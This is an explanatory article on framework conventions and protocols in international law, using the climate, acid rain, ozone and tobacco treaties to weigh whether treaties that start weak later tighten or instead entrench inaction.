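# Framework conventions and protocols: whether treaties that start weak tighten in time

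## What a framework convention is and how it differs from other agreements

A framework convention is a binding treaty that states a goal, gives its members general duties and sets up permanent institutions, but leaves most specific obligations to later agreements. These are usually protocols, which are separate treaties, tied to the convention, that bind only the states that ratify them. Governments have used the design since the 1970s, mostly for environmental problems such as polluted seas, acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and climate change. In 2003 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) applied it to tobacco, and some lawyers now propose it for artificial intelligence. The first treaty in the series tends to be weak. Supporters expect the parties (the states and regional organisations that have legally accepted the treaty) to tighten it over time, while critics expect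 it to stay weak.

International law does not define the term "framework convention". Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, finds no fixed model either, but identifies features that such treaties share. They set objectives, lay down broad commitments and create a general system of governance, while leaving detailed rules and targets to parallel or later agreements. Under a definition quoted in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Ritual of Treaties as Gestures* (2022), national legislation can also supply the detail.

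### Objective, duties, institutions

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments adopted in New York on 9 May 1992, has all of these features. Its objective, set out in Article 2 (United Nations, 1992), is to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations in the atmosphere at a level low enough to avoid "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but the article gives no number. Depledge (2019) explains in *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC* that scientists in the early 1990s could not yet match concentrations to particular impacts, and that what counts as dangerous is ultimately a political question. Article 2 also covers any related legal instruments the parties later adopt, so every protocol has the same goal.

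Article 4 sets out the general duties. Every party must compile an inventory of its emissions, write and update a programme for limiting climate change and adapting to it, and cooperate on research and technology. The word "shall" makes these duties legally binding, but each party may take its own priorities and circumstances into account, which, as Depledge notes, leaves it considerable latitude. The article does not specify how ambitious the programme must be.

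The treaty also sets up institutions. The conference of the parties (COP) is the regular meeting, annual in this case, at which the parties review the treaty and take decisions under it. A secretariat runs the process, one subsidiary body advises on science and technology, another examines implementation, and a financial mechanism channels money to developing countries. These institutions matter more here than in most treaties. Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, describes the reason as a trade-off in which the less the parties settle at the outset, the more depends on the bodies that will settle the rest.

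### One obligation from signature to protocol

Article 4.2 is the closest the UNFCCC comes to an emissions target. Under it, the states listed in Annex I (the developed countries and the former communist states of Europe) were to "aim" to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The drafting is strange, with the deadline in one subparagraph and the baseline in the next, but Depledge reports broad agreement that the word "aim" makes this a soft target, not a legally binding limit.

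At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, 155 countries signed the convention. A signature signals that a state intends to join, but to become a party the state must ratify, a formal act that often needs a parliament's approval. Some join by "acceptance", "approval" or "accession" instead, which have the same legal effect. The European Community (1994), for instance, approved the convention by a decision of its Council.

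A treaty enters into force on the date it first binds anyone. For the UNFCCC, that was the ninetieth day after the fiftieth ratification. The United Nations (1992) Treaty Series shows that Mauritius ratified first, on 4 September 1992, that the United States was fourth, on 15 October, and that the count reached fifty on 21 December 1993, when Denmark, Portugal, Spain and the European Community all deposited their papers. The convention therefore took effect on 21 March 1994. States that ratified after the fiftieth were bound from the ninetieth day after their own ratification. Argentina ratified on 11 March 1994, so its duties began on 9 June.

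The drafters knew that the aim was too weak, so Article 4.2(d) required the COP to review the aim's adequacy at its first session. That review, in Berlin in 1995, led to a negotiating mandate and then to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which gave the Annex I states individual, legally binding targets adding up to a cut of at least 5% from 1990 levels over 2008–2012. But a protocol is a new treaty, so states had to sign and ratify it separately before it could enter into force. The United States, which had ratified the convention quickly, never ratified Kyoto, so its target never became binding.

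### Protocol, amendment, annex, decision, declaration

A protocol is only one way governments can add to a framework convention. The alternatives differ in how hard they are to adopt and in whom they bind, and governments negotiate a good deal over which to use. The UNFCCC's rules are as follows.

| Instrument | How governments adopt it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | By consensus, since the convention provides no vote | Convention parties that ratify the protocol |
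| Amendment to the convention | By consensus or, as a last resort, by three-fourths of the parties present and voting | Parties that accept it, once three-fourths of all parties have done so |
| New or changed annex | By the same vote as an amendment | Every party except those that formally object, six months after notice |
| COP decision | By consensus in practice | All parties politically; its legal force is often unclear |
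| Political declaration | Usually by consensus, at any meeting | Nobody in law |

An amendment changes the text of the convention itself, and the acceptance rule in Article 15 of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* makes that slow. The convention had 197 parties in 2019, so 148 of them would have had to accept an amendment before it bound even the states in favour of it. By 2019 the parties had never amended the main text. A protocol avoids this threshold because its negotiators write their own conditions for entry into force, and reluctant governments can stay out without holding up the rest.

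Annexes are lists or technical material at the back of a treaty. A change to an annex binds every party that does not object, whereas an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. Gehring warns that annexes described as "technical" can contain more than technical details. All the important rules in the 1946 whaling convention, for example, are in its schedule, which is changed this way. In the climate convention, the annexes determine which countries have the emissions duty, and Kazakhstan failed to gain enough support when it asked to join Annex I. The ozone regime goes further, since a two-thirds majority can tighten existing limits for every party, including those that disagree. Gehring knew of no other environmental treaty that had copied this.

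COP decisions are quick because no parliament has to ratify them, but they can be hard to adopt. The climate parties have never agreed on a voting rule for substantive matters, mainly because oil-exporting states insisted on consensus, so these decisions need consensus. That means roughly that nobody formally objects, but the chair judges whether consensus exists, and chairs have judged differently. In 2009, objections from six countries stopped the COP from adopting the Copenhagen Accord. A year later in Cancún, the president overrode Bolivia's objection on the grounds that consensus does not require unanimity.

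Gehring observes that treaty drafters tend to avoid the question of whether such decisions are binding, and parties tolerate the ambiguity because it lets them move fast. Governments mostly comply anyway, because they have given their word in front of the other parties and because the decision is often part of a bargain that would collapse if they abandoned it. This works well enough until a party with a lot at stake contests a decision.

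A political declaration states commitments without creating treaty obligations, and needs neither a convention nor a COP. Ministers at the Second World Climate Conference adopted one in 1990, before the UNFCCC existed. Commitments without legal force can later become binding. In 1983 the parties to the London Convention on dumping at sea recommended an end to the dumping of radioactive waste, and in 1993 they banned it under the treaty.

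### Complete treaties and hybrids

The older way of making treaties is to write all the rules on a single issue at once. Gehring borrows a term from economics and calls this a complete contract, as opposed to an incomplete one that deliberately leaves matters for later. A 1940 convention on nature protection in the Americas and a 1968 one for Africa followed the older pattern. Neither created institutions of its own to adapt or monitor the rules, and lawyers came to call them "sleeping treaties". Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, use "piecemeal" for a world of such treaties, each governing an isolated issue without leading to a regime.

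According to *Protocols for the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2000), an article in the WHO's *Bulletin*, states that use a framework convention need not resolve every substantive issue in one document and can take on obligations in smaller, more manageable pieces. Matz-Lück argues, however, that framework conventions and protocols are not in themselves easier to negotiate or more flexible, because they are subject to the same law of treaties as other agreements. Each protocol still needs its own negotiation and ratifications, but the convention provides a standing forum for negotiation and a date for the next meeting.

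Governments can combine the two patterns. The 1976 Barcelona Convention on the Mediterranean was an umbrella treaty, but a state could join only if it accepted substantive protocol obligations at the same time. Villalobos and Maas favour what they call a hybrid model. It would have a wide scope, and on issues where states already agree, it would also set specific obligations and create mechanisms to implement them.

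The Basel Convention of 1989, on trade in hazardous waste, is a good example of a hybrid. It was specific from the start about shipments, which required the importing state's informed consent. It left liability for damage to a protocol, which the parties adopted in 1999. Its history also shows how the choice of instrument can delay a binding rule. In 1994 the COP decided by consensus to ban exports of hazardous waste from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to all other countries. Some parties then argued that a COP decision could not alter their treaty obligations, so in 1995 the parties adopted the ban again as an amendment. Gehring found that the amendment still had no legal force in August 2006, and it took effect only in December 2019, 25 years after the COP's original decision.

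### Two cases where the name misleads

The WHO's tobacco treaty is called a framework convention and was intended as one, but in substance it is a hybrid. *World Health Organization's Framework Convention for Tobacco Control*, a briefing from the American Society of International Law, describes a plan for protocols on advertising, product regulation, illicit trade and liability. Yet the convention itself already contains detailed duties, including a minimum size for the health warnings on cigarette packs, and a party has to meet these even if it never ratifies a protocol.

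The Paris Agreement of 2015 has the opposite mismatch, since it is not called a protocol but works as one. Depledge treats it as a product of the same procedure as Kyoto: it shares the convention's objective, COP and secretariat, and a state that leaves the convention automatically leaves Paris too. The UN also files Paris under the climate convention, which is number XXVII.7 in its treaty records. The United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025) lists Paris as XXVII.7.d. The one large difference from a classic protocol is that each party writes its own target.

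A country must belong to a framework convention to be party to an agreement under it, but it can leave the agreement and stay in the convention, as the United States recently showed. Its withdrawal from Paris took effect on 27 January 2026, and it remained a member of the convention. On 27 February 2026 it gave the separate notice required to leave the convention, and the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026) puts the effective date a year later. Unless others follow, it will then be the only UN member outside the UNFCCC, according to Resources' *America's Great Global Governance Withdrawal Risks Global Climate Action*, and will lose the right to take part officially in the meetings.

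### Slowly worsening risks

Climate change and tobacco are both slowly worsening risks, which helps explain why governments chose framework conventions for them. The harm accumulates in small steps, and no single event forces governments to act, as an oil spill would. Each year's greenhouse gas emissions add only a little to the total, so there is never a year in which waiting one more becomes obviously intolerable. Smoking takes decades to kill. The costs of acting, however, come immediately.

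Governments facing such a risk usually have to start before they understand it. The UNFCCC's preamble notes "many uncertainties" about the timing, size and regional pattern of climate change, and Article 3.3 rules out using a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. A complete treaty is poorly suited to this situation because nobody can write rules for developments they can't foresee and, as Gehring argues, politicians will not accept costly obligations until they have reliable information about the problem. A framework convention lets governments start by gathering that information. European and North American governments did this with acid rain. Research on the drifting pollution began long before anyone could tell which countries' emissions were falling where. Under the governments' 1979 convention, a joint monitoring programme worked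 out how much sulphur dioxide each European country exported and imported, and the parties later used the programme to allocate emission targets.

Gehring records disagreement as well as uncertainty. In 1992 some governments would not accept a clause committing them to stabilise their carbon dioxide emissions, and the convention went ahead without one. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a treaty is vague because nobody knows enough or because some government refused to commit. More research directly reduces ignorance, and Gehring expects it to overcome some refusals too, since a government finds it awkward to keep resisting once an agreed method has shown that its pollution reaches its neighbours.

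## The argument that weak commitments tighten over time

The expectation that research will gradually overcome governments' reluctance is one part of the argument for starting with a weak treaty. The full argument has four premises.

1. More states join a vague treaty than a strict one.
2. Membership changes what those states know and what they want.
3. The treaty's institutions turn this change into stricter obligations.
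4. The tightening comes before the harm is irreversible.

All four conditions have to hold. A treaty that everyone joins stays weak if nobody's views change, and institutions that work well make little difference if the rules tighten only after the damage is permanent.

People who hold this view are usually called "transformationalists", a name that a critic, Downs (1998), gave them in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* because they expect membership to transform what governments want. Downs reduced their advice on treaty design to four rules: admit nearly every state, ask for little at first, require near-unanimity for decisions, and handle breaches by negotiation instead of sanctions. The last three rules support the first, because a reluctant government risks little by joining a treaty that sets no targets, gives it a veto over new ones and has no penalties for breaches. Some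 transformationalists would even replace the word "compliance" with "implementation", because they think talking about compliance turns problems into disputes.

Few people deny that vague treaties attract more members, but critics question whether the extra members are worth the less strict terms. Most of the disagreement is about whether membership changes the states that join.

### How membership might change a government

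The best-known claim is about shared science. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas argued that governments facing a technical problem they do not understand turn to "epistemic communities", networks of experts who agree on what causes the problem and roughly what to do about it. A treaty with a scientific body gives such a network an official audience. Good evidence for this effect would be a member government that changed its position after joint results came in, and did so earlier than a similar government outside the treaty. Downs doubts that membership makes this difference, because the media and campaign groups carry findings to non-members too, and he had seen no evidence that outsiders held back because they knew less. *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer, 2025) adds that no group of experts is likely to keep a monopoly on information for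 the decades that a large change of policy takes.

Regular reporting works by embarrassing governments that lag behind. Levy (1993), in *European acid rain*, called this "tote-board diplomacy", after the racecourse board that shows running totals of bets. Governments publicly announce the cuts they will make, these pledges are tallied at the treaty's meetings, and a government that has pledged nothing has to explain itself at home and abroad. To confirm the effect, one would look for a laggard that acted soon after it was exposed, when neither falling costs nor a change of government could explain the action.

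Repeated meetings may also create expectations that governments find hard to disappoint. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *The New Sovereignty* (1995), argued that states seldom break treaties deliberately. They blamed most breaches on ambiguous wording, a lack of money or staff, and the time that economic and social change takes. Their remedy, which they called managing compliance, is to publish what each party is doing, settle what the treaty's words mean and help parties that cannot afford to comply. With enough practice, governments come to trust the process. *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* (Bodansky and Diringer, 2010) illustrates this with the European Court of Human Rights, which had issued only nine judgments by 1970, when many states still refused its jurisdiction. By 2010 every member state had accepted the court's jurisdiction, and it was deciding more than 1,500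 cases a year.

If Chayes and Chayes are right, parties should correct their breaches once others clarify the rule or supply the money. Downs expects this to fail often. Negotiators tend to leave wording ambiguous because they could not agree, so later talks to clarify it will stall on the same points. A government also partly chooses how much staff and money to give a treaty. Downs adds that governments can meet for decades without changing their minds, as Greece and Turkey have over Cyprus.

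Treaty membership can also shift the balance of opinion within a country. A ministry hires staff to compile the emissions inventory and attend meetings, and their careers then depend on the subject. Companies that sell filters or substitute chemicals gain a reason to want stricter rules. The treaty can be credited with this shift only if the offices and lobbies appeared after it and then pushed their government towards a tougher position. Evidence of this is thin even for a successful treaty. Byrne (2015), in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, lists empowering domestic supporters among that convention's weak points.

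The remaining claim is that a treaty makes later cuts cheaper, because firms that expect regulation invest in alternatives. If the investment follows the treaty, the treaty helped to bring about the later cuts, but if the alternative was already on its way, governments merely agreed to do what had become cheap. Downs believes that the second pattern is more common and that changes in prices, usually after some technical advance, move governments far more than deliberation does. In one of his examples, the Paris Commission, a body regulating pollution of the north-east Atlantic, found it much easier to ban oil-based drilling fluids in new offshore wells because water-based fluids had become available.

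### From changed views to stricter rules

A government that has changed its mind still has to get the other parties to rewrite the treaty. De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel (2013) describe one way to do this, which they call experimentalist governance, in *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance*. The parties agree on a broad goal and let each member, or bodies below the national level, decide how to pursue it. Members then report their results, their peers review the reports, and the parties revise the rules based on what worked.

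De Búrca and colleagues expect the method to appear where governments cannot write comprehensive rules in advance, civil society is active, and the parties have no fundamental disagreement. Their claim therefore applies to a treaty that is vague because governments are uncertain, but not to one that is vague because some of them refused to commit.

Ease of revision also differs from a ratchet, in which commitments can tighten at each round but are not meant to loosen. Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, distinguishes flexibility that lets all the parties change the rules when knowledge improves from flexibility that lets one party depart from rules that stay in place. He found that uncertainty explained the flexibility of the original Kyoto Protocol well, but that later additions owed more to bargaining power and to governments' wish to lower their own costs. Bodansky and Diringer,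 who favour a gradual approach to climate change, say that nothing about it is inevitable. Even the European Community went backwards in 1966, when its members agreed to limit the majority voting that their founding treaty provided for.

### Acid rain

The Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution (LRTAP) is one of the two cases that supporters cite most. In the late 1960s, Scandinavian scientists argued that sulphur from other countries was acidifying their lakes. According to *Combatting "Acid Rain"*, most people then thought of air pollution as a local problem that taller smokestacks would solve, and the main polluting countries did not want to pay to protect places far away. According to Gehring, the Nordic countries spent about a decade looking for a forum, trying the Council of Europe and the OECD before they succeeded at the UN Economic Commission for Europe, to which both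 sides in the Cold War belonged.

The polluting states would join only if the convention set no numerical limits. In 1979 the parties promised to "endeavour to limit and, as far as possible, gradually reduce" air pollution, and Byrne notes that this wording made it hard to identify a breach. The convention did provide for research, monitoring and regular meetings. The protocols that followed became steadily more specific.

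| Year | Agreement | Main obligation |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Convention | No numerical limit |
| 1985 | First sulphur protocol | Cut emissions, or their flow across borders, by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993 |
| 1988 | Nitrogen oxides protocol | Hold emissions at 1987 levels by 1994 |
| 1991 | Volatile organic compounds protocol | For most parties, a 30% cut by 1999 |
| 1994 | Second sulphur protocol | A separate limit for each state, from an 87% cut for Germany to 4% for Greece |
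| 1999 | Gothenburg Protocol | National ceilings for four pollutants by 2010 |

Tote-board diplomacy is easiest to see in the years before the 1985 protocol. West Germany, which had opposed controls in 1979, changed sides in 1982 after reports that its forests were dying. In 1984 Sweden and a group of like-minded governments declared that they would each cut sulphur by 30%. This "30% Club" shamed the governments that stayed out, and the protocol adopted its figure. But Poland, Spain, the United Kingdom, the United States and Yugoslavia, which had all joined the convention, declined to join the protocol. This is good evidence that they had joined in 1979 because the convention's commitments were vague.

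Shared science influenced the later protocols. A flat 30% cut ignores where the sulphur lands, so scientists mapped "critical loads", the amount of pollution that each area could absorb without significant harm. IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, built a computer model called RAINS that negotiators used to find the cheapest set of national cuts for a given level of protection. This is why Germany and Greece accepted such different figures in 1994. Governments still limited the cuts because of cost. They left the most sensitive 5% of each map square out of the calculation, and then agreed to close only 60% of the gap between actual pollution and the critical loads.

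Sulphur emissions have since fallen by more than 90% in most countries of the region, according to IVL, a Swedish environmental research institute. *The Most Successful Air Pollution Treaty You’ve Never Heard Of*, a commentary from the World Resources Institute, credits the convention with preventing 600,000 premature deaths a year in Europe. That figure holds only if the treaty caused the cuts, and Byrne reports doubts about this for the first sulphur protocol. Some scholars think its parties met the 30% target mainly because heavy industry was shrinking and energy policy was changing for other reasons.

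The United Kingdom is the best test of whether membership converted an unwilling state. It stayed out of the 1985 protocol, but in 1994 it promised to cut sulphur by 80% from 1980 levels by 2010. In between, it took part in meetings and joint monitoring, accepted a 1988 European Community directive that required large cuts from its power stations, and privatised its electricity industry, whose new owners were replacing coal with cheaper gas. Any of the three could explain much of the change, and they happened at about the same time.

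### The ozone layer

The ozone treaties tightened faster than any others of their kind. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, destroy the layer of ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. Governments meeting in Vienna in March 1985 could not agree on how to control CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted others to ban them in spray cans, as several of the group already had, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. The governments settled for the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and exchange of information. They also asked the UN Environment Programme to continue the negotiations. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

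The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It required industrialised countries to freeze their use of CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989 and to halve it by 1998. In London in 1990, the parties replaced the 50% cut with a phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had about ten years longer at each stage. The tightening came early enough to stop the damage from growing without limit. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, and scientists do not expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition until about 2066.

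The protocol's adjustment procedure made these changes unusually quick. If the parties fail to reach consensus on a stricter limit or an earlier date for a chemical already on the protocol's list, a two-thirds majority can decide. Under the 1987 text, that majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the listed chemicals. Since the London changes, it has had to include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, so neither group can outvote the other. An adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, without ratification. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment. The parties have agreed on all their adjustments by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have made consensus easier to reach, since a lone objector knew it could lose, but there is no recorded vote to confirm this.

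The case fits the transformationalist argument less well than its reputation suggests. The Vienna Convention did not enter into force until September 1988, a year after governments had adopted the protocol, so being bound by the convention cannot have changed anyone's views in time for Montreal, though negotiating it may have. The protocol also broke all four design rules Downs listed. Gehring records that 58 states and the European Community attended the conference, but only 25 states and the Community signed at once, including most of the major polluters. The protocol had numerical limits from the start, allowed majority decisions, and barred its parties from importing CFCs from countries that stayed out. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the London meeting had created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and every country in the United Nations eventually ratified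 the protocol.

Industry's position had also begun to change. Downs argues that the United States could lead because its main producers had responded to the scientific evidence by developing substitutes, which gave DuPont and Allied Signal a reason to lobby for international controls. The timing is less clear than this implies, because DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if there was a market. The prospect of American and international rules therefore helped make compliance affordable. This supports the claim about cheaper technology, though the companies were responding to the threat of binding limits rather than to a vague convention.

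### Downs, Danish and Barsoom's test

Two famous successes cannot show how often the method works, because weak treaties that stayed weak tend to be forgotten. George Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom tried to correct for this in *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000), and Downs's 1998 article gives the team's early results. They started with 50 environmental agreements from a UN register, all in force and signed by the United States. Fourteen had every feature that transformationalists recommend. Another seven were "sequential", meaning that a smaller group of states had made an agreement with much stronger enforcement and admitted others later.

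The team measured each agreement's depth of cooperation as the change in members' behaviour between its signing and the most recent published account of its effects. The median sequential agreement was 53% deeper than the median transformational one, and nearly a third of the transformational agreements seemed to have achieved nothing. The difference in depth remained after the team allowed for the number of members. Membership of the sequential agreements had also grown by an average of 308%, so strict terms at the start had not stopped others from joining later.

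These results seriously undermine the view that weak treaties reliably tighten, but they are weaker evidence that stricter ones would have done better in the same circumstances. In a group of only seven agreements, one or two that grew quickly can raise the average. The measure of depth uses behaviour at signing as its baseline, so a country whose steelworks closed for commercial reasons would appear to have cooperated deeply. Some framework conventions had also had little time to tighten. The UNFCCC, for example, had been in force for only about three years when the team presented its data in 1997. Governments also chose these designs themselves, and states that already want to act are more likely to accept enforcement and would probably have cut more under any treaty. Downs called the data a first step and asked readers to treat them with scepticism.

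He also accepted that starting small is sometimes pointless. An agreement among developing countries to ban research on missile defences, for instance, would achieve little if the states able to do it stayed outside. In a related defence of gradual treaties, Byrne argues that a protocol among willing states may still be better than having no international standard, which is the likely alternative.

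Brunnée and Toope (2009), in *International Law and Constructivism*, object to the assumptions behind tests of this kind. They argue that international law influences governments by persuading them, so a treaty can have force without any formal penalty. But if persuasion works, it should eventually change what governments do, and Downs and his colleagues tried to measure that change.

### Design, cost and willingness

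Benveniste and colleagues have since reached a similar result with a different method and a much larger search. They looked through nearly 700 environmental agreements for goals that were specific and ambitious but not legally binding, such as the temperature limit in the Paris Agreement. They sorted the agreements into 73 groups by subject and found such goals in eight of them. The goals could have changed policy in only two of these groups, European acid rain and the ozone layer, and even there they mostly encouraged or slightly enlarged a coalition of states that already agreed. Reluctant governments hardly responded. The study is about goals, so it cannot rule out that monitoring or regular meetings had separate effects, but it suggests that the two best cases are exceptions.

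Comparisons within a single treaty are more useful for separating the effects of design and cost, because the institutions stay the same. In 1988, alongside the nitrogen oxides protocol, 12 LRTAP governments copied the 30% Club and promised to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 30% by 1998. Only three met the target. The forum and method were the same as for the earlier sulphur pledge, but nitrogen oxides were harder to cut because they come from millions of vehicles as well as from power stations. Another explanation, from Byrne, is that Scandinavian governments had led the sulphur pledge as a step towards binding limits, whereas campaign groups were the main force behind the later one. On either account, a public tally was not enough to produce the cuts.

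Membership of the European Union also made a large difference. The Union wrote LRTAP's aims into its own enforceable law and sometimes went further. It considered the Gothenburg Protocol so weak that it did not sign in 1999, and it acceded in 2003 only after adopting stricter ceilings for its own members. Several countries in Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia belong to the convention and can attend its meetings but have joined few of its protocols. They had less money to spend on cleaner plants and, for the most part, no Union law requiring them to do so.

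The ozone treaties allow a comparison of two procedures when costs and willingness to act were much the same. At the London meeting in June 1990, the parties tightened the limits on CFCs by adjustment and added other chemicals by amendment. The adjustment took effect for every party in March 1991. The amendment took effect only in August 1992, after enough states had ratified it, and bound only the states that had accepted it. The adjustment procedure saved 17 months for governments that had already agreed to act.

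## The argument that a weak start entrenches inaction

Critics argue that a weak first treaty makes stronger action later less likely, an outcome known as entrenchment. One of several ways they say this happens is that most framework conventions have nothing like the ozone parties' adjustment procedure. The entrenchment argument goes further than the finding by Downs and his colleagues that many weak treaties stay weak. A treaty can stay weak simply because governments do not want to act, in which case it does little harm, whereas entrenchment means that governments do less than they would have done without the treaty.

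Lawrence Susskind, a scholar of negotiation, made an early version of this argument in *Environmental Diplomacy* (1994). He argued that what he called the convention-protocol approach pushes negotiators towards vague wording that every government can sign, takes many years to produce a protocol, and lets politicians take credit at home for a treaty that requires little of them. He wanted to keep the approach but repair it, partly through contingent agreements, in which the parties settle in advance which stricter measures will apply if monitoring shows the problem getting worse.

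The argument depends on four mechanisms, each of which could operate without the others. Consensus gives the least willing state a veto, governments treat a minimum duty as the most they need to do, a treaty's existence reduces the pressure on them, and opponents gain time and a place to organise.

### A veto for the least willing state

The climate convention is the usual example. Its secretariat drafted rules of procedure before the first COP in 1995, using the Basel Convention, the ozone treaties and the UN General Assembly as models, according to Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*. Draft rule 42 followed ordinary UN practice by telling the parties to seek consensus but letting a two-thirds majority decide as a last resort. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and their allies objected, acting, according to Grist, on the advice of climate denial groups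 based in the United States. The UNFCCC record of the draft rules shows that the parties got round the dispute by applying all of them except the one on voting, which they have never adopted.

The states that benefit from the veto can use it to block its removal, because adopting rule 42 would itself require consensus. When Papua New Guinea called for voting at Cancún in 2010, the parties had taken every COP decision by consensus, according to Scoop's *Mixed responses to PNG's call for voting at Cancun*. A year later, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed amending the convention to include a voting rule. Three-fourths of the parties could in theory have passed the amendment over the objections of the rest, but the parties did not put it to a vote.

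*Unanimity or standing aside* (2023) points out that negotiators usually read consensus as unanimity, which gives each of more than 190 parties a veto. Parties seldom need to use it, because negotiators drop wording that they expect someone to oppose. No COP decision called for less use of coal until COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, where India, with China's support, had "phase-out" changed to "phase-down" at the last moment. Consensus also causes delay. Under draft rule 16, an item that the parties cannot finish goes automatically onto the agenda of their next session. Power Shift Africa's *What is Rule 16 of the UNFCCC?* describes how this happened in 2026 to a text on the global goal for adapting to climate change, which negotiators had to put off until COP31 in November.

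Majority voting would probably change less than its supporters hope. A majority can adopt a decision over a government's objection, but that government can still ignore the decision or leave the treaty. A veto in the COP also does not stop willing states from acting together elsewhere. The United Kingdom and Poland declined to join the first sulphur protocol, and other states went ahead without them.

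Governments can also reverse a consensus rule. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), either side in a dispute could block a ruling. When governments created the World Trade Organization (WTO) to replace that system, they agreed that a ruling would stand unless every member, including the winner, voted to reject it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that governments would not have accepted the deeper trade commitments of that time without this protection against cheating. The change shows that governments can agree to give up a veto, but these governments wanted the new trade deal enough to do so.

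### The minimum treated as the maximum

A government that has met its treaty obligations can cite its compliance when campaigners ask it to do more. Before the treaty, they could compare its conduct only with what scientists recommended. Trade law sometimes also makes it harder for a state to exceed an international standard. Under WTO rules on food safety, a national measure that conforms to the international standard is presumed lawful, while a state that wants stricter protection has to justify it scientifically.

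Leaving the targets for later creates a related problem, which Susskind described as a penalty for constructive unilateral action. If negotiators later demand a percentage cut from a baseline year, a state that acted early starts from a lower level and has already used its cheapest options. The United Kingdom complained of this when other governments chose 1980 as the baseline for sulphur, because its emissions had already fallen a good deal since 1970. A convention that leaves the baseline open therefore gives even willing governments a reason to wait. The UNFCCC reduced the problem by naming 1990 at the outset.

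Environmental treaties generally let parties do more than the minimum, and the Montreal Protocol explicitly allows it. Some parties do more, such as the European Union, which adopted stricter ceilings than the Gothenburg Protocol required. If the minimum holds any governments back, it is more likely to be those that might have gone further under pressure but have no strong wish to. A government that dropped a stricter plan after the treaty set a lower standard would be evidence of this. A government that stops at the minimum is weak evidence, because it might have done even less without a treaty.

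### Less pressure on governments

Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist who studies environmental negotiations, goes further in *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020). He argues that governments sometimes deliberately create bodies that cannot make or carry out policy, and that these bodies hide the failure of the talks that produced them. In an interview with the Ecopolitics Podcast, he explained that when the public demands action, governments can point to the body they have already created and say nothing else is needed, which makes collective inaction look legitimate.

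One of his main examples is the UN Forum on Forests. Governments failed to agree on a forest treaty at the 1992 Earth Summit, talked for most of the decade and set up the forum in 2000. Every UN member belongs to the forum, which meets regularly and in 2007 produced a voluntary agreement on forests. Governments that had opposed a treaty could support all of this without giving anything up.

The parties to a framework convention can adopt protocols, as the climate parties did at Kyoto, so the convention is not empty in quite this sense. But if they never use that power, the convention can give them the same cover for inaction as one without it.

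It is much harder to show that pressure on governments falls. At each climate COP, journalists and campaigners can ask every government what it has done, and this attention might be weaker without an annual meeting. Dimitrov's case is stronger on forests, which get less publicity. But opponents had blocked a forest treaty eight years before the forum existed, so the forum cannot explain their original refusal and at most made it easier to maintain.

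### Time and a forum for opponents

The dispute over rule 42 is good evidence that opponents organise around a treaty. Campaigners against climate policy found governments that shared their aim and advised them on a point of procedure that few voters would hear about. Industries can also see from the negotiating schedule when to expect a decision, and each postponement gives them longer to sell their products. Governments tend to postpone the issues they dispute most. WHO members, for example, adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025 but left the sharing of pathogens, and of the vaccines made from them, to a later annex.

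Time that governments spend negotiating does more damage when harm accumulates. A power company that builds a coal plant during negotiations expects to run it for decades, which gives its owners and workers a reason to oppose later limits.

Supporters of stricter rules gain a forum too. Small island states formed an alliance in 1990, shortly before the climate talks began, and have had far more influence in those talks than their economies would give them elsewhere. Opponents of stricter rules would have lobbied national parliaments even without a treaty. Time can also help supporters if an industry expects limits and works on substitutes, as the CFC producers did.

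### Why high compliance can be a bad sign

Defenders of gradual treaties often reply that states mostly keep their promises, even when nobody punishes breaches. In 1996, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted this finding but doubted what others inferred from it. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

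Governments choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break. Counting breaches is therefore misleading unless one also knows how difficult the rules were. Downs and colleagues called this difficulty the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Since nobody can observe what they would have done, Downs and colleagues suggested estimating it from either conduct at the time of signing or the trend in the years before. A treaty that requires a 10% cut from a state whose emissions were going to fall by 9% anyway has a depth of only one percentage point, and the state will almost certainly comply.

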